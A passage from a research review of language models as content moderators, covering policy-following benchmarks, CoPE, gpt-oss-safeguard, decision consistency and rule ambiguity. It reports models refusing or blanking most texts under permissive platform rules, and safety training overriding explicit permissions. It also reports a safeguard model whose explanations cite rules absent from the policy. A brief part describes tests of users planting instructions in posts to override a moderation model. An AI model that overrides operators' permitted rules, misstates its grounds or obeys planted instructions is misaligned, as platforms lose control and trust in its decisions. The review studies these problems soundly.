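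More seriously, the formulas don't always match the rules in the prompt. One commenter described teachers as pawns of an organised leftist group. Another asked why Canada would want more Somali refugees, claiming that many were involved in violent crime. DECO labelled both comments as breaking the intent rule, and for each comment at least one model was marked wrong for answering "safe". But the rule in the prompt is about carrying out harmful behaviour, which neither comment clearly encourages, though both are hostile and a platform could reasonably prohibit them. A model that answered "safe" may have followed the text of the rule more closely than the formula does, so Gemini's recall of 0.25 probably understates its performance.

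The instructions formula has a similar flaw. A survivor's vivid account of an assault could score above 3 for harm and above 4 for detail, and would then count as usable instructions. The 98% agreement with annotators suggests this rarely happened in the sample they checked.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with looser and stricter thresholds, and the intent and instructions rules remained the hardest pair to separate. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one particular threshold, but the scores could still be mistaken, or the formula could measure the wrong thing. Individual cases with an obvious answer are stronger evidence. For example, Llama flagged the question about killing a person even though the instructions rule explicitly allows texts that only request guidance.

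### Rules that permit what looks harmful

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rules that allow content the models would normally flag. It applied four sets of rules, each written for a different imaginary setting, to the same 2,000 texts. Anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed. The rules for an esports chat, for instance, prohibited only hatred based on sexual orientation or religion, insults about gender, and discrimination over disability. The rules for reviews on a shopping site prohibited every kind of insult. Calling someone an idiot was therefore acceptable in the chat but not in a review.

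No model did very well. Averaged over the four settings, F1 was 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.60 for DeepSeek-v3.1 and 0.54 for GPT‑4o mini. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised the average for six models from 0.58 to 0.61. Dong and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training overrides the permission when a text contains very offensive words, citing GPT‑4.1's precision, which was 0.72 on shopping reviews but 0.51 on the esports chat.

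That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because precision depends on the share of texts that are prohibited. The dataset's counts of each kind of offence imply that the esports rules prohibit at most about a quarter of the texts, while the shopping rules prohibit at least 30%, and probably far more, since they cover all insults. That difference could explain the entire drop. A better test would count how often each model changed its decision on the texts that are acceptable in one setting and prohibited in the other.

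In the benchmark's other task, the model has to name every violation in each of 1,400 texts, of which 980 contain at least one. Of those 980, 81% break several rules, partly because the researchers had a language model merge simple texts into more complicated ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1, which pools all the labels, but only 0.54 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each kind of violation. Macro-F1 gives drug abuse, with 34 cases, as much weight as insults, with 575. Gemini was therefore much better at common violations than at rare ones. This matters when the penalty depends on the violation, since a platform might give a warning for an insult but suspend an account for a racist one.

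Models supplied many of the reference labels here too. DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT‑4o labelled the texts, and human experts decided only when all three disagreed. The same three models were then tested. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1 both had a micro-F1 of 0.83 on the task with several violations, among the best results, but their own labels had helped determine which answers counted as correct.

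Reasoning had mixed effects. It raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 across the four settings from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. With reasoning, both models found fewer of the violations in texts that contained several, and DeepSeek's average response time rose from about 10 seconds to 70. Li and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning when they deleted rules, but they tested it on only one small model.

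OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused or returned nothing for more than 90% of texts under three of the four sets of rules, and the larger gpt-oss-120b did so for 38% to 46%. Dong and colleagues left both models out of their results.

### Exceptions and conditions

Policies are harder to apply than lists of prohibited acts because one rule can change the effect of another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, examined this using the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They divided the policies on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury into 93 small rules and labelled 92 relations between them, of four types:

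- In an override, an exception replaces the usual outcome, as the forum's exception for reporting slurs does.
- In gating, a rule applies only if a condition holds. A platform might prohibit a graphic image only when the user is celebrating the violence.
- In a threshold relation, one rule changes where another draws the line, for example by allowing an image with a warning label.
- Independent rules both apply to the post, but neither affects the other.

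The benchmark has 2,166 posts, each with an image and text. In four separate tasks, models identify the rules that apply to a post, name the relations between rules, judge whether they have enough information to decide, and make the decision once they have the missing information. The fourth task keeps the post and the policy the same and varies the audience (general or children) and the purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety).

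The first four columns of results below are macro-F1 scores out of 100. The last is the percentage of posts for which the model reached the right outcome in every context.

| Model | Rules that apply | Relations | Enough information | Outcome in context | Every context right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5 |
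| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.8 | 35.2 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 33.2 |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8 |
| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2 |

LLaVAGuard, a specialised safety model, was the best of all the models at recognising prohibited content, with an F1 of 83.7 on rules of that kind, but it scored zero on three of the four types of relation. Llama Guard 4's failure to adjust to Bluesky's policy fits the same pattern, in which safety training makes a model better at detecting familiar harms but does not teach it to apply a written policy.

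The relation scores probably understate how well the models moderate, because naming a relation is a different skill from applying it. A person can respect an exception without knowing that researchers call it an override. The last column is more relevant to moderation because it measures whether decisions change correctly with the context. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got every context right for 35.4% of posts, compared with 84.2% for the human experts. A single mistake meant the whole post counted as wrong, but the experts faced the same standard.

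More than half of the posts lack information that could change the outcome, and the models often failed to detect this. Lu and colleagues added the small rules and their relations to the prompt, which raised scores by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT‑5.4's by 3.8. Prompting the models to reason first helped even less, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 4.4 points.

The labels are better than those in the other two benchmarks, although models also helped produce them. GPT‑5.5 and Claude 4.6 each judged every post twice. Human experts decided every post on which the four judgments differed, and audited 300 of those on which they matched.

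### Training a model to obey any policy

Developers have responded by training models to apply whatever policy they receive. For CoPE, Chakrabarti and colleagues assembled training data in which the same post has different correct answers under different policies. One policy might allow users to repeat a slur when reporting that someone used it, while another prohibits slurs in all circumstances. The bus-stop post would appear with both policies, labelled acceptable under the first and a violation under the second. A model that relied on its general sense of what is hateful would get one of them wrong, so the model has to use the text of the policy to get both right.

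The data took several steps to build:

1. The team wrote a moderately strict "seed" policy for each of seven areas, such as hate speech, self-harm and drug sales.
2. A language model reworded the policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT‑4, labelled the same posts under both versions.
3. People reviewed only the posts that received different labels, and revised the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the labels under the two versions matched with an F1 above 0.9.
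4. The team wrote four variations of each seed policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict, and labelled the posts again under each.
5. In some areas, they also made small changes to the definitions, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. A seed policy could produce 15 to 25 policies in this way.

CoPE is a version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, trained on combinations of policy, post and label. It gives a single yes-or-no answer.

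Chakrabarti and colleagues say that each policy must give one clear answer for every post, as far as language allows. If a policy simply prohibits "offensive content about protected groups", a model can do well by guessing what most people find offensive. But the model has to use the policy's definitions and lists if the policy prohibits calls for violence, defines violence and lists the groups. They therefore require that people applying a policy independently agree with an F1 of at least 0.9. However, the procedure they describe measures whether SafetyKit gives the same labels under two wordings of the policy, so a tool could do well by consistently applying a reading that people would dispute.

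On posts and policy variations kept out of its training data, CoPE had an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech, 0.90 for toxic speech, 0.89 for sexual content and 0.88 for self-harm. GPT‑4o, an older and much larger OpenAI model, scored 0.87, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.88 in the same categories. Both models did worse on harassment, where CoPE scored 0.73 and GPT‑4o scored 0.30. GPT‑4o wrongly flagged no posts for harassment but caught only 17% of violations. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset from other researchers, the two models tied at 0.84.

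These results are good for such a small model, but they don't fully establish that it follows the policy. The unseen policies were variations on the same seed policies that CoPE was trained on. The F1 for each area also doesn't measure how often the model changed its decision when the policy required it. If two policies disagree on only 10% of posts, a model that gives the same answers under both can still average 95% accuracy across them. Testing CoPE on pairs of conflicting policies, as Zhang and colleagues did with other models, would be more informative.

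CoPE's training also left out some of the hardest rules, those that require judging whether a claim is true or what the author intended, and used only English. The forum's exception for slurs depends on the user's purpose, so it might fall outside what CoPE learned. A successor, *CoPE-B-A4B*, comes from Zentropi, the company that Chakrabarti and Willner work for. It uses the newer Gemma 4 and accepts up to 256,000 tokens (pieces of words), enough for even the longest platform policies. Zentropi describes it as substantially better at following different policies.

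Li and colleagues similarly train their own model on examples that each have a different list of rules, so it can't memorise the rules or their order. The model must also cite each broken rule by number, which lets a moderator check the verdict against the policy. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on their main benchmarks.

A model that follows any policy it is given will also follow a bad one. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use CoPE to censor political speech more efficiently. They suggest licences that forbid mass surveillance but concede that these are hard to enforce. The safety training that makes a general model disregard a platform's rule allowing swearing might also make it refuse to help a censor.

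### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on its internal tool Safety Reasoner. It trained Safety Reasoner to label content under a policy by rewarding labels that matched the judgment of human experts. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

The most relevant test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) puts several policies in the same prompt. A model is correct on a text only if its labels match the reference labels under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. The much larger GPT‑5, with reasoning, was correct for 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%.

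A model can score below 50% and still be right on each policy most of the time. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently of the others, would be right on all five about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy for each one.

Before the additional training, the larger gpt-oss model scored 32.5% on the same test, almost 14 points lower than after it. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022, the training raised the model's F1 by only 2.5 points, from 80.4% to 82.9%. The benefit of the training is much clearer when the model has to keep several policies apart, and an ordinary benchmark would not have shown most of it.

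OpenAI says the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that don't reflect the policy in the prompt. A moderator who relies on the model's explanation therefore can't assume that a rule it mentions is actually in the policy.

Users can also try to override the rule by writing instructions to the model in a post. OpenAI tested whether user messages could make its models output a phrase that their instructions prohibited. In one test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the original gpt-oss model, and the larger version also did slightly worse than its original. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't intend the safeguard models for chat. But moderation models read text from people who may want to avoid enforcement, so similar tests with posts and policies would be worthwhile.

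### Rules with more than one defensible answer

All these tests require a correct answer for every combination of post and rule. The researchers obtained these answers by making the rules precise, using formulas or panels of models, or leaving out difficult cases. For instance, Lu and colleagues removed posts that remained ambiguous after expert review. The tests can therefore show that a model ignores a clear change in a rule, such as a deleted prohibition or an explicit permission, but they reveal much less about how it handles vague words.

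The missing information in RuleSafe-VL is a different problem from disagreement over what a rule means. If a decision depends on whether children will see an image, someone can supply that fact, and the policy will then determine the outcome. Moderators who disagree about whether a post makes its purpose "clear" may already know all the facts and differ only on what the word requires.

Suppose the forum changes its exception from "clear" to "reasonably clear", and a model still flags the version of the bus-stop post that lacks its last sentence. The model may have ignored the new word, or it may have taken it into account and still found the purpose too unclear. The decision is the same either way, and without agreement on what "reasonably clear" means, there is no reference label to check it against.

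## Whether the same post gets the same decision

Consistency is easier to test than correctness because the test needs no reference label. If a forum's software passes a post on Monday and flags the same text on Tuesday, its decisions are inconsistent, even if the forum's moderators can't agree on which one was right.

The same post may get different decisions for three reasons. The model may have answered exactly the same prompt differently, someone may have reworded the policy or changed its layout without meaning to change the rule, or the forum may have replaced the model. Software settings can reduce the variation between runs, but not the differences between wordings or between models.

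### Accuracy and agreement

Two models with high accuracy scores can still disagree about the same post. Suppose each decides 95 of 100 posts correctly. If both get the same five posts wrong, they agree on all 100, because there are only two possible answers. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on ten, the maximum. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5 on average (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 100).

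In general, the share of posts on which two models disagree is the sum of their error rates minus twice the share that both get wrong. Accuracy gives the error rates but not how many posts both models get wrong. The same formula applies to one model given two versions of a prompt.

### Repeated runs

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each score by the temperature, raising *e* to the result, and dividing that by the total for all tokens, a formula given in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024). If VIOLATION scores 2.0 and SAFE scores 1.8, with no other candidates, the software picks SAFE 45% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% of the time at 0.1. At 0, it always picks VIOLATION because that has the higher score.

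At a temperature of 0, the model picks its highest-scoring answer, but rewording the policy or changing the model alters the scores, so the decision can still change. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0.

Even at a temperature of 0, the answer can change between runs. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the total. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change that order. A post's scores may therefore depend slightly on how many other posts arrived at the same moment. If the top two scores are almost tied, this slight difference can reverse them.

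Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested whether a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gives the same output for the same text. Running each text alone twice gave identical results. Running the texts in batches of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

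A model that answers with a single word makes only one such choice, so only borderline posts are at risk of getting a different verdict. If the model reasons first, it makes hundreds of choices, and an early change can alter the rest of the reasoning. At a rate of 0.19% per token, 300 tokens of reasoning would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one change if the changes were independent, though many of those changes would not affect the verdict.

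It is less clear how much this affects results overall. Atil and colleagues did an early study of repeated runs at supposedly deterministic settings. *M-GATE* puts the resulting changes in accuracy at a few percentage points, while *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes them as double-digit. The study used general multiple-choice questions, so neither figure is strong evidence about moderation.

A platform can also miss the problem by testing too narrowly. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but at 256 tokens it changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of cases. A fair test would use posts of different lengths under realistic traffic.

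### The same rule in different words

Palla and colleagues tested how the wording of category descriptions affected GPT‑4o mini's decisions on 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform. The model received a short description of each category, such as hate or self-harm, and had to choose a category or answer that the request broke no rule. The researchers rewrote the descriptions in five ways: with altered punctuation, with bullet points, concisely, at length, and in plain language for annotators. They ran each version five times.

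The bullet-point version had the highest accuracy and the long version the lowest. The concise version and the one with altered punctuation had nearly the same accuracy, at 78.97% and 78.90%, but GPT‑4o mini labelled some requests differently under the two. It was wrong about 21% of the time with each version, so its labels could have differed on as many as 42% of requests.

In another test, Palla and colleagues changed only the format of the policy, from plain text to XML, YAML or JSON, which are standard ways of labelling the parts of a document for software. This was a cleaner test because the wording stayed the same. The change in format also affected accuracy, though they show the spread only in a chart.

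Rewording a rule can accidentally change what it covers. The original hate policy covers characteristics "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization", while the version for annotators refers to "other similar traits". A request that attacks people for having red hair might break only the annotators' version, in which case a model would be right to give different answers under the two versions.

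Larger models were less sensitive to wording, but even among the most capable, accuracy on hate was about five points higher with the annotators' version than with bullet points, although average accuracy was nearly the same. For a 2026 article, Grossman, Mensah and Stamos interviewed students who had built moderation bots for the chat platform Discord. The students found the bots accurate but too sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt.

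When Majumdar and colleagues replaced Bluesky's written rules with typical past decisions, Gemma 4, a newer model, kept the same label for 82.4% of the posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Many of the changes were between related categories, such as pornography and sexual art. But 27 posts went from safe to prohibited, and the annotators had judged 22 of those safe.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, a bachelor's thesis (Santos, 2026), found that adding a definition of hate speech made a small, older model less consistent. Santos simulated repeated runs by drawing 50 answers from the model's probabilities. The result may be due to the higher temperature used for prompts with definitions (4.3 and 5.0, compared with 3.1 without one), since a higher temperature by itself makes answers more varied. At a shared temperature of 2, the model was about equally uncertain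 with and without a definition.

Earlier messages in a conversation are also part of the prompt. *AMEL* (2026), a study of 12 models, describes five ambiguous moderation cases that GPT‑4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten. When the conversation already contained a long series of "no" answers, the model approved some of the same content and gave new reasons. These were the most extreme cases in the study, but repeating the original prompt would not have revealed the inconsistency. A platform can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for every post.

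### Retrained classifiers

Some choices that affect a decision have nothing to do with the policy. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting weights and the order of the training texts. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a leading public model and tested them on four datasets.

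For 34.2% of the texts, at least two of the first classifier's 35 versions gave conflicting labels. Pairs of versions disagreed on an average of 8.3% of texts. A second classifier, with 16 versions, produced conflicts on 23.9% of texts, and its pairs disagreed on an average of 6.9%. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models with similar overall accuracy make different predictions about individual cases.

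The 34.2% figure partly reflects the number of versions, because one version deciding differently is enough to count as a conflict. The 8.3% figure is more informative for a platform, because it means that about one decision in twelve would have been different with another seed.

The rate would probably be lower on ordinary posts, because Gomez and colleagues chose datasets that are difficult for classifiers. The public model was right on only 58% of the texts in one of them, DynaHate. Their classifiers are also small, older models trained on labeled examples instead of being given a written policy. When a platform puts its policy in a prompt, the company that built the model has already chosen the training seed.

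The conflicts were more common for some kinds of text than for others. With the first classifier, they affected about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% of texts attacking women or men. With the second, they were more than twice as common for racist texts as for sexist ones. The versions disagreed more on texts that had also divided human annotators, but they sometimes disagreed even when the annotators had been unanimous, which is harder to explain by the text being unclear.

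### Competing products

Differences between companies' products can be much larger. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT‑4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The study used templates to generate more than 1.3 million sentences, most of them hateful. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and most added a call for exclusion or harm. Using the same templates for every group showed how the scores changed with the target.

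On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences was 0.94 from Mistral's moderation service and 0.51 from Perspective. The systems differed more about some groups than others:

| Target of the same hateful sentences | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.42 (OpenAI's moderation service) | 0.94 (Mistral's moderation service) |
| Christians | 0.59 (Perspective and GPT‑4o) | 0.97 (Mistral's moderation service) |

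Scores for hate based on sexual orientation, race and gender were higher and more uniform than scores for hate based on education, class or special interests.

The scores somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because the systems use different scales. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the data that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. The two services can therefore make the same decision despite different scores, and a sentence that both score at 0.50 would be flagged only by OpenAI's. Perspective only scores toxicity and doesn't decide whether to flag a sentence.

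The researchers deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech. Whether "woke people" are a protected group depends on the definition, so some of the disagreement is about what the rule should be. The same applies to sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude scored those with racial slurs between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Such sentences would clearly violate the forum's rule.

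The study is therefore good evidence that a platform shouldn't rely on a product's built-in idea of hate speech, but weaker evidence about what happens when every model receives the same detailed policy. The general models it tested are also out of date. The 2026 models in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark all received Bluesky's policy and mostly agreed with each other, but that benchmark doesn't compare target groups. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing their results with human perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication.

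### Why arbitrary decisions matter

Gomez and colleagues compare a classifier whose decisions depend on the random seed to a judge who flips a coin. The judge may be right as often as any colleague, but the person who loses the case deserves a better reason than chance. The harm is also hidden, because a user who sees only one decision can't tell whether an equally good model would have decided differently.

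They base the argument on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty under which restrictions on speech must have a basis in law and must not discriminate. They acknowledge that the treaty mainly binds governments, not companies. The comparison to a coin toss is also an exaggeration. When versions of the classifier disagreed about a text, the average split was about 86% to 14%, so most versions usually agreed.

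The developer picks a random seed once, rather than tossing a coin for each post, so two users who post the same sentence get the same decision. That isn't guaranteed if the model's answers vary between runs. The choice of seed is arbitrary, as is a speed limit of 50 instead of 52, but drivers can read a speed limit and obey it, while users can't adjust their posts to a seed.

Human moderators are inconsistent as well. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that it is hard to coordinate decisions among hundreds or thousands of reviewers. *The Gray Area*, by Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a case in which moderators had taken opposing actions. Almost half of those actions were in cases that involved a bot, and the communities were mostly political or controversial. But a case could count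 as disputed only if a second moderator acted on it, so the study missed some disagreements.

A platform that replaces many moderators with one model may therefore become more consistent. Gomez and colleagues would answer that moderators can at least explain why they interpreted a rule differently, whereas a change of random seed gives no reason for a different decision. That is true of careful moderators, but less true of tired ones working through a queue.

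A consistent model repeats its mistakes. If it can't recognise the exception for quoted slurs, it will delete every post like the bus-stop story, whereas a team of moderators would leave some of them up. The problem grows when many platforms use the same model. If five platforms each wrongly removed 5% of harmless posts and their errors were independent, the chance of all five removing the same harmless post would be about 3 in 10 million. If they shared one model and one policy, it would be 1 in 20. Repeated errors are easier to find and correct, provided someone is looking for them.

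### Fixed prompts

The simplest way to make decisions more consistent is to keep the model version, prompt and settings fixed. Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, so that a platform can trace a changed decision to the edit that caused it. They also recommend testing several wordings before choosing one, because testing only one can't show which decisions depend on the phrasing.

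Removing the remaining variation between runs takes more computing. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changes when they used a more precise number format, which takes roughly twice the memory and computing power. Another option is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it can double the running time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead tried training small models to make their choices by wider margins. On a set of maths problems, this cut the share of answers altered by batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

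A platform that rents a model from another company may not control these settings. Even if the same post gets the same decision every time, that decision still depends on the wording and model the platform happened to choose.

### Voting among models

Voting deals with that more directly, by making the result depend less on any one choice. Gomez and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If every text with a conflict split the models 86% to 14%, two models picked at random would disagree on 24% of those texts, while two separate panels of three, each deciding by majority, would disagree on about 10%. Across all the texts, disagreement would fall from 8.3% to about 3.5%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because some texts split the models almost evenly, and two panels would still disagree on those nearly half the time.

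Whether voting also improves accuracy depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Three models that are each right 95% of the time would reach 99.3% by majority vote if their errors were independent, but would stay at 95% if they all made the same mistakes. Models trained on similar data probably share many errors.

Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining models to reduce the differences between target groups, but they didn't test this. A vote among their seven systems would also have combined seven companies' ideas of hate speech, which might not match the platform's own policy. Voting makes more sense when every model receives the same policy, but a panel of three still costs about three times as much as one model of the same size.

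### Sending split cases to people

A platform can instead send the posts that classifiers disagree on to a human moderator. Some evidence supports this. Gomez and colleagues' classifiers disagreed more on texts that had divided people, and Alipour and colleagues found that language models did worse on disputed Reddit cases than on undisputed ones. When classifiers disagree on a text that people find easy, a moderator can correct the error quickly.

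How many posts people would have to review depends on what the platform counts as disagreement between classifiers. With two of Gomez and colleagues' classifiers, about 8% of texts would go to a person. If the platform used all 35 and sent a text to review whenever any one differed from the rest, 34% would. Even 1% of Bluesky's posts would be nearly 40,000 a day.

Review also can't catch errors that the models share. If two models are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of posts, and a moderator will see all the other errors. If the models make exactly the same errors, no post will go to review and 5% of decisions will still be wrong.

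The moderator's decision isn't necessarily right either. In *The Gray Area*, Reddit moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had been in the role an average of 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting newer ones, although it could also mean that newer moderators are reluctant to overrule senior colleagues. If the models disagree because a word in the policy is unclear, the moderator's decision settles only that post, and similar posts will keep coming back for review until someone rewrites the rule.

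## How ambiguity in a rule is measured and reduced

A platform that wants to fix its unclear rules can't find them just by reading the text closely, because a rule can be clear about some cases and unclear about others. *Causal Artificial Intelligence in Legal Language Processing* explains this "open texture" with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is hard to say whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Nobody would notice the problem if people only ever tried to bring cars into the park.

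Two recent studies measure ambiguity by having many readers apply a rule to the same cases, and they count the rule as more ambiguous the more the readers' decisions differ. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests rules for chatbots. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tests university speech codes and public proposals. Neither study used a platform's moderation policy, so applying their findings to social media is an inference.

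### Entropy across a panel of readers

He and colleagues start with a panel of "reasonable interpreters". To qualify, an interpreter must rely on the rule's text, have some legal or practical basis for reading it a certain way, and reason without contradictions. Each one decides whether a case complies with the rule. The researchers then calculate the entropy of the decisions, which measures how mixed they are. If a share p of the panel says yes, the entropy in bits is

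−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose twelve moderators review the bus-stop post without its last sentence. Nine say it complies with the forum's rule on slurs and three say it doesn't. The entropy of their verdicts is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. It would be 0 if all twelve agreed, 0.41 if one dissented and 1 if they split evenly. A rule's score is the average entropy of the verdicts over many cases.

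He et al. adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, a list of principles for training its chatbot, Claude. They had five open-weight models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) use the rules to judge real conversations between people and chatbots from WildChat, a public collection. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

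Models would sometimes disagree even about a perfectly clear rule, because they make mistakes. If each of five models independently misjudged 5% of cases, at least one would disagree with the others on about 23% of them. The least disputed rules that He and colleagues list have about that level of disagreement (21% and 24%), so their wording may cause none of it. Independent mistakes alone would push disagreement past 50% only if each model were wrong more than about 13% of the time. Unclear wording therefore probably causes much of the disagreement on the 20 most disputed rules.

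The most disputed rule requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. The models disagreed about it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. One likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A reply that corrects a spreadsheet formula neither recognises nor denies such a right, and the rule gives no guidance for such replies. Most platform rules are prohibitions, which largely avoid this problem, since a post about spreadsheets obviously doesn't break a rule against slurs.

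The rule most like a moderation policy forbids negative, insulting, harassing or hateful responses. It was among the most stable rules when He and colleagues had one model read each rule in several ways. But chatbots seldom insult people, so the conversations probably included few hard cases. The same rule might be much more ambiguous on a social network.

The five models are older and fairly small, but stronger models also apply the same rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and had each judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. They would have agreed on 51% to 54% if each had flagged the same share of responses at random.

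In one of these disputes, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided one that contained no false statements. o3 accepted the response, but Claude judged that omitting established theories violated the requirement to be factual. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to differences in interpretation like this one, and suggest using disagreements to find the passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. They designed the requests to force a choice between two values, so ordinary requests would probably cause less disagreement.

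### One model, twelve methods of interpretation

He and colleagues also built a panel from a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, by telling it to read each rule in twelve ways, each based on a principle that judges use to interpret statutes. Under the "narrow" method, the model applies the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores their purpose, while under the "broad" method it considers what the rule's author wanted to achieve. Under "negative implication", it treats a list as complete, so the rule doesn't cover anything the list leaves out.

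These methods can lead to opposite decisions under the forum's rule. A word that insults transgender people is probably a slur under the broad method, but arguably not under negative implication, because the forum's definition doesn't mention gender identity.

The two panels ranked the same rules very differently. The rule on equality had the highest entropy across the five models, but one of the lowest (at most 0.03) across the twelve methods that used only Qwen. Qwen evidently interpreted that rule consistently, but the other models interpreted it differently. The rule that responses must discourage and oppose torture had the third-highest entropy across the twelve methods, yet the five models all agreed on it in 76% of conversations. An ambiguity score therefore depends on the panel as well as the rule, and a platform that tests a rule with only one model may miss disagreements that will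 appear when it switches to another.

He and colleagues also examined how models interpret rules when they aren't told which method to use. In cases where a model's narrow and broad readings led to opposite decisions, they checked which reading matched its default decision. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but most leaned towards narrow readings of a rule on avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, one of the rules closest to a hate-speech policy. A platform that wants to know how its model interprets a particular rule therefore has to test the model on that rule.

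### Prescribing a method

One way to reduce disagreement is to tell every model to use the same method of interpretation. He and colleagues tested this on all 5,000 conversations, with the five rules on which their five models had disagreed most. The table shows the average entropy without a prescribed method, and with the methods that produced the least and most disagreement.

| What the response must do | No method | Lowest of twelve | Highest of twelve |
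|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best method reduced entropy by about a quarter to a third, but a typical method reduced it by less. For the equality rule, the average across all twelve methods was 0.71. Negative implication worked best for the rules on equality and human control, but worst for the rule on assumptions about the user.

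A method can also create disagreement where there was none. He et al. compared the drop in entropy on cases that had divided the models with the rise on cases where they had agreed. For the rule on humanity's benefit, the rise was larger with eleven of the twelve methods. Average entropy still fell with all twelve, because the models had agreed on only about 14% of cases. This side effect would matter more for a rule that was already clear in most cases, as many platform rules are.

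Telling a model to read a rule broadly or narrowly also reversed its original verdict in many cases, so the forum can't choose a method of interpretation just because it produces the most agreement. If the forum wants to protect transgender users, negative implication is the wrong method, however consistently the models apply it. The platform doesn't have this choice with a criminal statute, because the courts determine how to read it.

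### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule, which He and colleagues automated in two ways. In the first, they gave a small model a rule and three conversations that had caused disagreement, and the model proposed ten new versions of the rule. They kept the version with the lowest entropy on a set of difficult cases and repeated the process until the improvement became negligible. In the second, they trained the small model by rewarding rewrites that reduced disagreement and changed few characters.

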